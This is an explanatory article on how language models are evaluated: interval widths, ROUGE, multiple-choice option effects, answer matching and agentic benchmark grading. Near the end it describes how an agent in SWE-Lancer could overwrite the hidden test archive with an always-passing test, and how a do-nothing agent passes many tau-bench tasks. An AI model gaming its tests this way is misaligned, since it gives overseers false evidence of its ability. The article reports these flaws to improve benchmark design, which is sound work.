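| College mathematics, 7 of 12 | 58% | 32% to 81% |
| Logic puzzles, 5 of 10 by the official key | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| Links between genes and diseases, 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| For comparison, 90% on MMLU's 14,042 questions | 90% | 89.5% to 90.5% |

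The model would fail nearly half of such problems at the lower end of the programming interval and one in twenty at the upper end. Comparing models on 12 problems is just as uncertain. If two models could each solve 70% of such problems, their scores would still differ by three or more problems about a quarter of the time. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would have taken more than 200 problems.

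These intervals are rough because they assume the questions were drawn at random from a larger pool. LeetCode contests are designed to run from easy problems to hard ones, and some of the college mathematics problems are variants of each other, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent tests.

A narrow interval also doesn't make a test good. It accounts only for luck in the choice of questions, so it would be just as narrow if MMLU's answer keys were wrong or if multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to real work. MMLU measures something limited very precisely. The o1 study covered a much wider range of abilities, but for most of them its results could not distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

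### Radiology reports and ROUGE

For the radiology task, Zhong and colleagues randomly picked ten of 317,339 reports from a Chinese hospital. The model read the radiologist's written description of each scan, not the scan itself, and had to state the main findings or diagnosis.

The researchers scored its answers with ROUGE, a family of measures that count how much of a reference text reappears in another text. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words:

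ROUGE-N = (sequences of N words in the reference that also occur in the answer) / (all sequences of N words in the reference)

ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

These measures can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the reference reads "no new nodule in left lung". The answer "new nodule in left lung" states the opposite, but it contains five of the reference's six words and four of its five word pairs, so it scores 0.83 on ROUGE-1 and 0.80 on ROUGE-2. The answer "the left lung is free of fresh nodules" is correct but scores 0.33 and 0.20. ROUGE doesn't distinguish harmless changes of wording from dangerous ones, though it takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and can be useful for comparing summaries in bulk.

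| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.3019 | 0.0448 | 0.2841 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.2999 | 0.0656 | 0.2667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2855 | 0.0615 | 0.2552 |
| o1-mini | 0.2582 | 0.0586 | 0.2449 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1346 | 0.0154 | 0.1269 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.0600 | 0.0154 | 0.0600 |

Zhong and colleagues write that o1-preview ranked highest of the six models, but it did so only on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and came fourth on ROUGE-2. Its lead over GPT-4-turbo on ROUGE-1 is 0.002, or a tenth of a word in a 50-word reference. With only ten reports, a different random draw could easily have reversed the order. The much larger gap between these two models and GPT-3.5-turbo is more likely to be real, though it may partly reflect differences in length or format.

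One of the published examples, a radiology report, contains errors that the numbers don't reflect. The hospital's conclusion mentions nodules in both lungs, a breast mass that had shrunk with treatment, and gallstones. The model reported a nodule in the left lung and a scar-like strand in the right, but not the breast mass or the gallstones. Zhong and colleagues comment on how closely the model's report follows human writing patterns, but a radiologist marking it would probably have started with the missing findings.

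### Expert impressions without a marking scheme

In chip design, Zhong and colleagues compared o1-preview with ChipNeMo, a language model adapted to the field. They used six prompts and judged o1-preview better on every type of task, mostly because its answers were more detailed and covered more complications.

In at least two cases, the detail in o1-preview's answers hid a lack of necessary knowledge. One prompt asked how to run many random tests in the testgen framework. ChipNeMo gave the specific command with its settings. o1-preview wrote several pages of general advice based on made-up commands and told the reader to substitute the real ones. Another prompt asked for code in an unnamed program, "TOOL1". ChipNeMo used what appear to be the program's own functions, while o1-preview guessed at the language and advised the reader to adjust the script. An engineer at the company would probably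 have found ChipNeMo's answers more useful.

The third type of task was to summarise a bug report in which one engineer asked another to list needs, timelines and priorities. ChipNeMo summarised the discussion. o1-preview instead wrote the second engineer's reply, inventing a schedule for November and December 2023 and proposing to raise the bug's priority. Zhong and colleagues treated the schedule as a strength. They also planned to test the scripts against human-written ones in realistic conditions, but they report no such test.

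For the anthropology and geology task, specialists wrote five new questions, so the model couldn't have seen them in training, and then marked the answers. They gave every answer 5 points, with comments such as "like a professor in paleoanthropology". But Zhong and colleagues write that the model lacked creative thinking and couldn't go into the finer details of particular issues. If an answer with those faults can still get 5 points, the marks can't show how good it is.

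The geology question also contained the answer. It described angular stones embedded in marine mudstone and included the statement that glaciers and drifting ice could have carried them there. The model agreed and explained how the process works. The explanation may well be good, but the model didn't have to work out what had moved the stones. If the experts had fixed a rubric in advance, they would have had to decide what a 3-point answer looks like, and they might then have noticed that the question was too easy.

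### What the study did well

The contest problems suited a quick test of a new model. Zhong and colleagues used LeetCode's weekly contests 413 and 414 and biweekly contest 138, which were among the most recent at the time, so the problems were almost certainly newer than the model's training data. An automatic judge ran each program, so an answer could not pass just by being eloquent or resembling a reference text. The hospital reports were private, so the model was unlikely to have seen them either.

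The college mathematics task best shows what a test with open-ended answers can add. Zhong and colleagues set 12 problems and read every solution in full, judging seven correct, four incorrect and one questionable. They also explain how the model failed all three of the harder problems in discrete mathematics, which deals with whole numbers and other separate objects.

In one of these, o1 had to prove an identity for all pairs of number sequences that meet certain conditions. It suggested a relation that would make the proof easy, built one pair for which the relation holds, and concluded that it holds for every pair. In another, a famous problem from the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 had to prove that a certain expression is a perfect square whenever it is a whole number. It tried small values, noticed that the results were squares, and then assumed the pattern in its proof,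 which made the argument circular. o1 attempted both problems repeatedly but never produced a correct proof of either.

A test that checked only final answers would have missed mistakes like these. Zhong and colleagues asked the model to determine whether an infinite series converges and to show it in two ways. One method was correct and the other was invalid, but comparing the model's answer with a key that contained only "converges" or "diverges" could not have revealed the invalid one.

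The researchers also guarded against memorisation in this task by asking for a proof of a well-known theorem twice. Each time they let the model assume a different intermediate result, so that it couldn't just recite one standard proof. It succeeded both times. They concluded that it did better on abstract problems with short arguments than on simple-sounding problems with long ones. This fits Gao and colleagues' later finding that a model can complete most steps of a problem and still fail to solve it.

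The study's breadth also revealed weaknesses that a narrower test would have missed. The model translated a Cherokee sentence meaning "Roosters crow at dawn" as saying that the chickens were going to their coop because of the foxes, and supported this with a detailed but largely wrong grammatical breakdown. Its plan for a children's art class was complete but more rigid than a specialist's approach. Some of its room layouts had overlapping furniture.

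Each of these observations could become a proper test. For example, Zhong and colleagues report only that furniture overlapped in a small number of cases, but a program could count the overlaps in a thousand rooms. They acknowledge that their social media results are not comprehensive, which they attribute to OpenAI's policy restrictions, and they recommend larger datasets for public health.

### Which claims the evidence supports

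The study's examples, though few, are enough to show that o1-preview could solve recent contest problems, prove some advanced theorems and write plausible answers in many specialist fields. The model also sometimes treated an example as a proof. These results are for a 2024 model and are weak evidence about current ones.

The study can't support precise success rates. The 83.3% fairly describes the model's results in three contests but is a poor estimate of its general ability. The abstract makes this worse by reporting the perfect score in high-school mathematics but not the 7 of 12 in college mathematics. One of the ten high-school problems only required finding the difference between 120% of 30 and 130% of 20.

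A claim of human-level performance requires a comparison with people doing the same tasks under similar conditions. Zhong and colleagues write in the abstract that the coding result surpasses many human experts, but their table of coding results contains no human scores. The radiology evaluation used the human report as the reference text, so it could not show that a model's report was better.

The claim of progress towards AGI implies that o1-preview improved on earlier models, but most of the tasks report results for o1-preview alone. Without GPT-4o's answers to the same questions, a reader can't tell which abilities were new. Around the same time, ARC Prize ran o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o on the same public set of puzzles, and both o1 models did better than GPT-4o. That result covers a far narrower range of abilities, but it is better evidence of progress.

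The claim about memorisation holds for the new expert questions and the recent contests, which were hard to memorise in September 2024. But the suite also draws on SciQ, MedMCQA, film reviews from a long-standing public dataset and problems from a well-known textbook, any of which could have been in the model's training data.

### Release and later use

Zhong and colleagues presented AGI-Benchmark 1.0 as a resource for other researchers and wrote that it would be available on the code-sharing site GitHub. There is little sign that others have used it. A copy of the page for *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* on Hugging Face, where researchers share models and data, lists no linked datasets, models or demonstrations. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark can be in use without such links, which appear only when someone cites the paper in the right place.

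The suite would be hard to reuse. The radiology reports are private, and researchers must sign an agreement to get the medical notes for the anonymisation task. The chip-design and anthropology tasks have no written marking scheme, so a second team could ask a newer model the same questions but could not score its answers on the same scale.

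## How much of a multiple-choice score comes from the answer options?

In some comparisons on identical problems, showing a model the answer options raised its score by more than 30 points, while in others it lowered the score. The effect depends on the model, the wrong options (distractors) and how strictly the tester marks free-text answers, so there is no fixed amount to subtract from a multiple-choice score to get the free-text score.

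### Choosing an answer and producing one

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, treat choosing and producing an answer as different tasks. A model producing an answer has to find a correct one among all the texts it could write, while a model choosing an answer only has to separate one correct option from a few wrong ones, in a list guaranteed to include a correct one. A model that could reliably check any single answer would pass every multiple-choice test by checking each option. But a model that always picks the best of four options may still be unable to tell whether a single answer, shown without alternatives, is right.

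One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The gas gains about 2.9 joules per kelvin (J/K) and its surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is 0. Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's change. Without options, it answered 2.89 J/K. With ten options, it got 2.88, which wasn't listed, and picked the closest value, 3.2 J/K. The correct option, "0", was the only one without a unit, so a model could have picked it as the odd one out without using any physics.

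### Accuracy with the question hidden

Choices-only accuracy is the share of multiple-choice items a model answers correctly when it sees the options but not the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick answers from the options alone. For each benchmark, they trained the model on the training set if there was one and on half of the test set otherwise, then tested it on items it had not trained on.

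| Benchmark | Options | Random guessing | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% |

The right answers were easier to pick out from the options alone in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, although MMLU-Pro's extra options were meant to make the test harder. If the model recognised some answers and guessed the rest at random, it recognised 19% of MMLU's answers ((39 − 25)/75) and 34% of MMLU-Pro's ((41 − 10)/90). Chandak and colleagues point out that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro. A model trained on thousands of them can probably learn their style. In one biology question, the right answer was also much longer than the other nine options.

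These figures measure how much information the options contain, and most models extract less than that. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro with the question hidden. Raman and colleagues also tested models without such training, and most of them gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's.

### Knowledge and shortcuts

A model that knows the subject can also find the right option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with the questions hidden. GPT-5 Mini scored 49% on MMLU, ten points more than the specially trained Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 scored 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC Prize's puzzles.

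Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was shown, but in just 15 when only the answer options were shown. Longer reasoning added little to accuracy.

Balepur and colleagues then read 180 pieces of reasoning that three models had written about ARC items with the question hidden. The models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns among the options and tried to guess the question. They also used shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number. When a model guessed a question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. On ARC, the models used shallow cues more often when they answered incorrectly.

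Answering correctly without the question is not always cheating, because a model that can reconstruct a biology question from four lists of cell parts, and then answer it, knows some biology. The evidence that models do this has limits, since some may have seen the items in training and a model's written reasoning may not show what determined its choice. Balepur and colleagues tested the second possibility in several ways, for example by duplicating an option to see whether the reasoning mentioned it, and found no sign that the reasoning concealed the basis for a choice.

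Some correct answers still came from shortcuts. In one item, the question was what would best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

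*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, distinguishes items that models can answer with the question hidden from items it flags as containing real shortcuts. Models were much more accurate than usual on the first group and slightly less accurate than usual on the second. Many of the items that models can answer without the question may therefore simply be easy or familiar.

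Choices-only accuracy should not be subtracted from the ordinary score. If a model scores 95% with the question and 50% without it, it may well know the answers to most of the items it got right without the question. Choices-only accuracy is more useful as a warning that a benchmark needs a free-text check.

### Filtering items and changing their order

An obvious remedy is to delete the items that a model can answer without the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for each item, eight times in random orders, and removed the items it got right five or more times. This left 8,128 items, on which Haiku then scored 20% with the question hidden, below the 25% expected by chance.

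Stronger models still did well on the filtered items with the question hidden. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, GPT-5.4 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0%. Most of the weaker models were close to chance. The models could have memorized the bank, which had been public since July 2024, but they did no better on items whose wording they could partly reproduce. Chandak and colleagues found a similar problem with GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag. Given only the options, their trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

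A model can also score above chance by favoring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered Ukrainian items, but it chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the items. Choosing A that often regardless of the question would give a score of 28.7%.

Ovcharov separated a model's preference for certain answer positions from its use of the options' content by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks the positions at rates q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄. It scores q₁ when the right answer is in position 1, q₂ when it is in position 2, and so on. The rates add up to 1, so the model's average score over the four placements is exactly 25%, whichever positions it prefers, and anything above that comes from reading the options.

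On 400 items, Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% when the right answer came first and 65% when it came last, and averaged 36%. It strongly favoured the last option but could sometimes identify the right answer. GPT-5.6 scored about 50% in every position, so shuffling the options, the usual remedy for position bias, would not have lowered its score.

The format of the options made more difference than filtering did. In LEXam, a benchmark based on Swiss law exams, four-option items list several statements in the question and offer choices such as "i and iii". These choices mean nothing without the question, and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% when it was hidden. Ovcharov compares only two legal benchmarks, but the difference clearly arises because each option in the Ukrainian exam is a complete legal statement, which a well-informed reader can judge as true or false without seeing the question.

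### What the options add when the question is visible

Raman and colleagues presented the same problems in five ways to measure how much the answer options help a model that can also read the question. Tests that hide the question don't measure this.

| What the model sees | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Options only | How much the options reveal by themselves |
| Question and options together | The usual multiple-choice score |
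| Question only | The free-text score |
| Question first, then the options after it has reasoned | Whether it matters when the options appear |
| Options that include "none of the above" | Whether the model relies on a right answer being present |

A model's multiple-choice score was a good guide to its free-text performance when the model reasoned before seeing the options and then had to pick a letter immediately. If it could reason after seeing the options, it could test them or work backwards from them. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when given the question and options together than when given the question alone, and the gap was larger for reasoning models.

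Some of this gap is ordinary luck, which Raman and colleagues remove with a measure they call exploitation. Let A_FT be a model's free-text accuracy, A_MC its accuracy with options and k the number of options. If the options help only by allowing a guess, the know-or-guess formula for MMLU scores applies, with A_FT as the share of answers the model knows. The expected score is

A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k = 1/k + A_FT(k − 1)/k

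Exploitation, E, is the amount by which the actual score exceeds this:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

Suppose a model scores 80% on ten-option questions and 65% on the same questions in free text. Then E = (0.80 − 0.10) − 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.115. Guessing explains 3.5 points of the 15-point gap, and the other 11.5 depend on the options in some other way. With four options and the same two scores, guessing would explain 8.75 points and E would be 0.0625.

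*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), which tests models' intuition about training neural networks, gives some support to the guessing assumption. When the researchers varied the number of options from two to ten, four models' scores closely followed the same formula, with a fixed share of known answers for each model. The fit is close partly because it includes the one-option case, where any model scores 100%.

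E is an imperfect measure of "exploitation". It counts partial knowledge, because a model that uses what it knows of the subject to rule out eight options does better than guessing. E also cannot exceed (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k, so if a model scores 95% in free text on ten-option questions, E is at most 0.045, however good the model is at using options. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this limit for OpenAI's o3, which scored 77% in free text.

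The third weakness is that E rises whenever the grader rejects a correct free-text answer. Raman and colleagues' program rounds the reference answer to as many decimal places as the model gives, then requires an exact match, so it marks 2.887 wrong if the reference is 2.89. In the example above, if the model's true free-text accuracy were 70% and wrongly rejected answers had lowered the measured score by five percentage points, correcting the score would reduce E from 0.115 to 0.07.

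### A test with newer models

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these objections in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They used 670 four-option problems in atmospheric science. In one condition, the model picked a letter. In the other, it saw no options and wrote a program to calculate the answer, which had to be within 5% of the reference.

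Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without. GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% and 49.6%. Ran and colleagues then accepted calculated answers within 20% of the reference and corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing. For Gemini, the gap was still 30.8 points. (Their correction puts known answers on a scale from 0 to 100%, so their gap is E multiplied by k/(k − 1). Gemini's E would be about 0.23.)

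Faulty answer keys explained part of the remaining gap. The researchers found defects in 19 of the 67 templates used to generate the problems. Removing those templates raised the calculated scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, because a model can often pick the intended option even when the key is wrong. This left a gap of 12 to 27 points across the models tested. Some weaker models may also have struggled to write a working program, but stronger ones did about as well in code as in prose on a related set of problems.

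These gaps apply to calculation problems. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake can often notice that its answer isn't among the options, or get the question right by choosing the closest number. History questions offer less opportunity to do either.

### The nearest option and "none of the above"

Ran and colleagues found that a model could earn a point despite a wrong calculation. It often reached the same wrong value with and without answer options, but when it had options it chose the nearest one, sometimes after writing that its own value was not on the list. In Raman and colleagues' tests, this explained about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. In the remaining cases, the model must have used the options in other ways, such as eliminating some or trying each one in the problem.

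Removing the correct option shows how strong this tendency is. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed it from mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro and warned GPT-5 mini that there might be no valid answer. A correct choice earned four points, a wrong one lost one point, and declining to answer scored zero. In one published example, the model calculated the same value for an infinite series as it had when the correct option was available, then picked the closest remaining option.

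Raman and colleagues used a gentler version, adding an option meaning "none of the above". With the question hidden, reasoning models chose this option 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggested that they were treating the test as a possible trick. The reasoning models' lead over other models fell from 12.6 points to 5.3.

When models were given the question, they chose "none of the above" more selectively. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was right 85% of the time when it chose that option, but it did so on only 58% of the questions where "none of the above" was the correct answer. On the rest, it picked a wrong answer from the list.

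### Pooling the options of several questions

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures models' use of elimination without grading free-text answers. It combines the options from several questions on the same passage or topic into one list and asks the model to match each question to its answer. Five four-option questions, for example, produce a pool of 20 options. A model that recognises the right answers should do as well as before, but one that relied on ruling out three weak distractors now also faces plausible answers to the other questions.

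The strongest model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 89.8% on MMLU-Pro in the normal format and 88.6% with pooled options. It lost more on GPQA, falling from 88.7% to 81.2%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, fell from 42.6% to 25.0% on MMLU-Pro. Longer prompts don't seem to explain the losses, because models did at least as well as in the normal format when the researchers filled the pool with unrelated answers.

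This can be reconciled with Raman and colleagues' finding that reasoning models benefit most from options. Pooling removes only the benefit of weak distractors. The right answer is still in the pool, so a model can compare its result with the list or pick the nearest value. Eltahir and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning where they could, and Raman and colleagues found the largest gains when models reasoned about the options. A strong model may therefore gain very little from elimination and still gain a lot from seeing the answer.

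Eltahir and colleagues also deleted two of every five correct answers from pools about long reading passages and told the models to write "none" if an answer was missing. Qwen3-32B still answered 99% of the questions whose correct answer had been deleted. When the same questions appeared separately, with "none of these" printed among the options, it picked one of the other options for 52%. How often a model says "none" therefore depends partly on the format. The printed option helped every model detect missing answers, but it also made ten of the eleven models reject more questions that had a right answer.

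### When options lower a score

Answer options can also lower a score. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven AI systems six real medical cases, each with and without options. The two verdicts differed in 16 of the 42 pairs. The system passed only in free text in ten of these and only with options in six. Six of the ten came from one neck-spine case, which all seven systems passed without options and only one passed with them. The marking also differed, since a multiple-choice answer needed sound reasoning as well as the right letter, so this is weak evidence about whether options raise or lower scores on average.

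Studies of medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) have also had mixed results. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 16.7 points higher in free text on 60 naturally worded cases, while a 12-billion-parameter model scored 10 points lower. The smaller model's gain came mostly from cases where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both plausible. In the second of two studies in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), free text slightly hurt performance.

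Adding options can lower a score because some options added as wrong answers are actually correct. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) expanded five-option questions to ten by borrowing options from elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers to 115 questions that it had answered correctly with five options, and in 102 of these it chose a borrowed option. With ten options, it scored 88.0% on ordinary questions but 62.6% on those that a simple rule flagged as negatively worded, such as "Which of these is not...?". In the five-option source, the two scores were about a point apart. The gap probably grew because an option borrowed from another topic is often a correct answer to a "not" question.

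Having to answer with a letter can itself lower a model's score. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found that models did significantly worse on sentence-completion tasks when they had to choose a letter than under cloze scoring. In cloze scoring, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the text and counts the most probable one as the model's answer.

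### Matching free-text answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching to make free text easier to mark. The model being tested receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, this answer and the reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. The second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

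To compare marking methods, they needed a measure of agreement that takes luck into account. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time and has learned nothing. Scott's π corrects for this:

π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If one grader marks a share p of answers correct and the other a share q, then P_e = m² + (1 − m)², where m = (p + q)/2. Perfect agreement gives π = 1, and agreement at the level expected by chance gives π = 0.

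For the grader that marks everything correct, m = 0.85 and P_e = 0.745, so π = (0.70 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) ≈ −0.18. Chandak and colleagues prefer π to the better-known Cohen's κ because, at a given level of agreement, κ is higher when a grader's overall pass rate is further from the true one.

The researchers first used MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems at the hardest level, and the researchers compared each grading method's verdicts with the program's.

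| Method | Agreement with the true result (π) |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges the free-text answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the answer to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matches the answer to a reference | 0.98 |

Of the errors in multiple-choice grading, 85% were cases where the model got credit for a problem it could not solve in free text. Judging each option separately produced a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43. Two methods can therefore produce nearly the same average score while giving the model credit for different problems.

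Comparing 0.26 with 0.97 makes multiple choice look somewhat worse than it is. Answer matching and the checking program grade the same response, but the multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt. If a model solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next, agreement falls even if the format has no effect. The agreement between two free-text attempts would be a better baseline for the multiple-choice figure.

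MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond have answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded four models' answers by hand, 800 for MMLU-Pro and 792 for GPQA Diamond. They kept only questions that had a single right answer and were specific enough to answer without the options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond. Recent matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference answer agreed less well with the humans, and multiple-choice scoring agreed even less. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers marked as correct. Because the humans also graded against the reference answers, this test could not reveal errors in those answers.

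On the GPQA Diamond questions that remained, removing the answer options lowered scores by more than 20 points, and the best of the 17 models tested scored about 60% without them. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings. Google's Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's output fell on MMLU-Pro, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Only some of these changes in rank were statistically significant.

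Changing the format doesn't always change how models rank. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered one day's questions about the news in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They scored between about 11 and 22 points lower in free text, but their order stayed the same. Eltahir and colleagues' pooled format also largely preserved the order on text benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. The format is most likely to change a ranking when the models' scores are close.

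Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. But more than half of the multiple-choice questions were unsuitable for it, and the remaining MMLU-Pro questions included far fewer from law, history and psychology. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers or several answers at once. The method also requires a reference that covers every acceptable answer, which rarely exists for a translation, a summary or a long report. Grading that kind of work requires a rubric or, for software, tests that run the program.

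## How is open-ended work graded, and how much does the grading decide?

The choice of grading method can move a score on open-ended work by tens of points, whereas two testers who mark the same multiple-choice answers with the same key get the same score. Testers who grade reports, programs or changes to a company's records can run tests on a program, check the final state of a simulated system, mark work against a rubric, or compare two pieces of work. Language models do much of this marking, and they make errors in addition to those the method causes.

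*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which helps testers find grading faults and other flaws. Its two main conditions are task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that a model can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a pass indicates success. Of ten popular agentic benchmarks, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. Some of these benchmarks now have successors, but the faults are typical of their methods.

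### Automated tests

For a coding task, the tester can run the model's program and check what it does. SWE-bench, the best-known example, takes its problems from faults that the maintainers of open-source Python projects have already fixed. The model gets the unrepaired code and a description of the fault, and writes its own repair without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. Others already pass and are rerun to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

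In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

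In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description left out. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name from the original repair that wasn't in the description, so a working repair that used another name could fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One original repair fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

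OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, and the 362 that OpenAI did not choose may include more. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems could explain most of the remaining 19 points.

Tests can also accept wrong programs. For example, a program that should replace only negative numbers with zero will pass even if it always returns zero, as long as all the test inputs are negative. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, compares each program's output with that of a correct program on random inputs. It varied the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, and Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

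SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but the agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password. It could therefore replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 avoids this by running its tests in a separate environment that the agent can't reach.

### Checks on the final state

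Many tasks, such as changing a booking or updating a customer's record, don't produce a program to test. For these, the tester can have the model work in a simulated system and then check the system's data.

AutomationBench-AA, a version of Zapier's benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, uses a program to grade 657 workflows in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other business software. The program checks objectives, which the model has to make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. The score for a task is the share of objectives the model completes, so completing three out of four earns 75%. If the model breaks a guardrail, for example by deleting another client's record, it gets zero for the task.

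A state check is unreliable when a model can reach the right state without doing the work. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and some of its customers make requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the correct final state is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The do-nothing agent would score zero on AutomationBench-AA because it would complete no objectives, even though it would break no guardrails.

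These checks can be too strict as well. OSWorld, a test of computer use, included tasks on live websites. When the websites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section broke, and a leading agent's score came out 28 points too low. A state check also can't assess qualities that the database doesn't record. It can confirm that an email went to the right customer, but not that its explanation made sense.

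### Rubrics and the rule for adding up

In rubric grading, a judge decides whether a report meets each criterion, and the tester combines the verdicts into a score. In an invented example, two models each submit five reports, and the judge checks each report against ten equally weighted criteria.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, report 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Criteria met, report 2 | 9 | 10 |
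| Criteria met, report 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Criteria met, report 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Criteria met, report 5 | 8 | 0 |
| **Score with partial credit** | 90% | 80% |
| **Share of reports with at least 7 points** | 100% | 80% |
| **Share of reports that meet every criterion** | 20% | 80% |

Model A's five reports score 90% with partial credit but 20% under the all-criteria rule. Model A is ahead of model B under two of the rules and far behind under the third. A's reports are probably more useful if the criteria they miss are minor, and B's are more useful if the client needs all of them.

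The business-school benchmark of Patel and colleagues shows the same effect with real answers.

| Model | Partial credit | Every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6% | 32.0% |

The ranking stays the same, but the gap between first and last grows from 6.8 to 17.6 points. The rubrics average nearly 14 criteria per question. If Sonnet's misses were independent, it would meet all 14 on only about 18% of questions, so its misses must have clustered in some answers, as errors on long tasks can.

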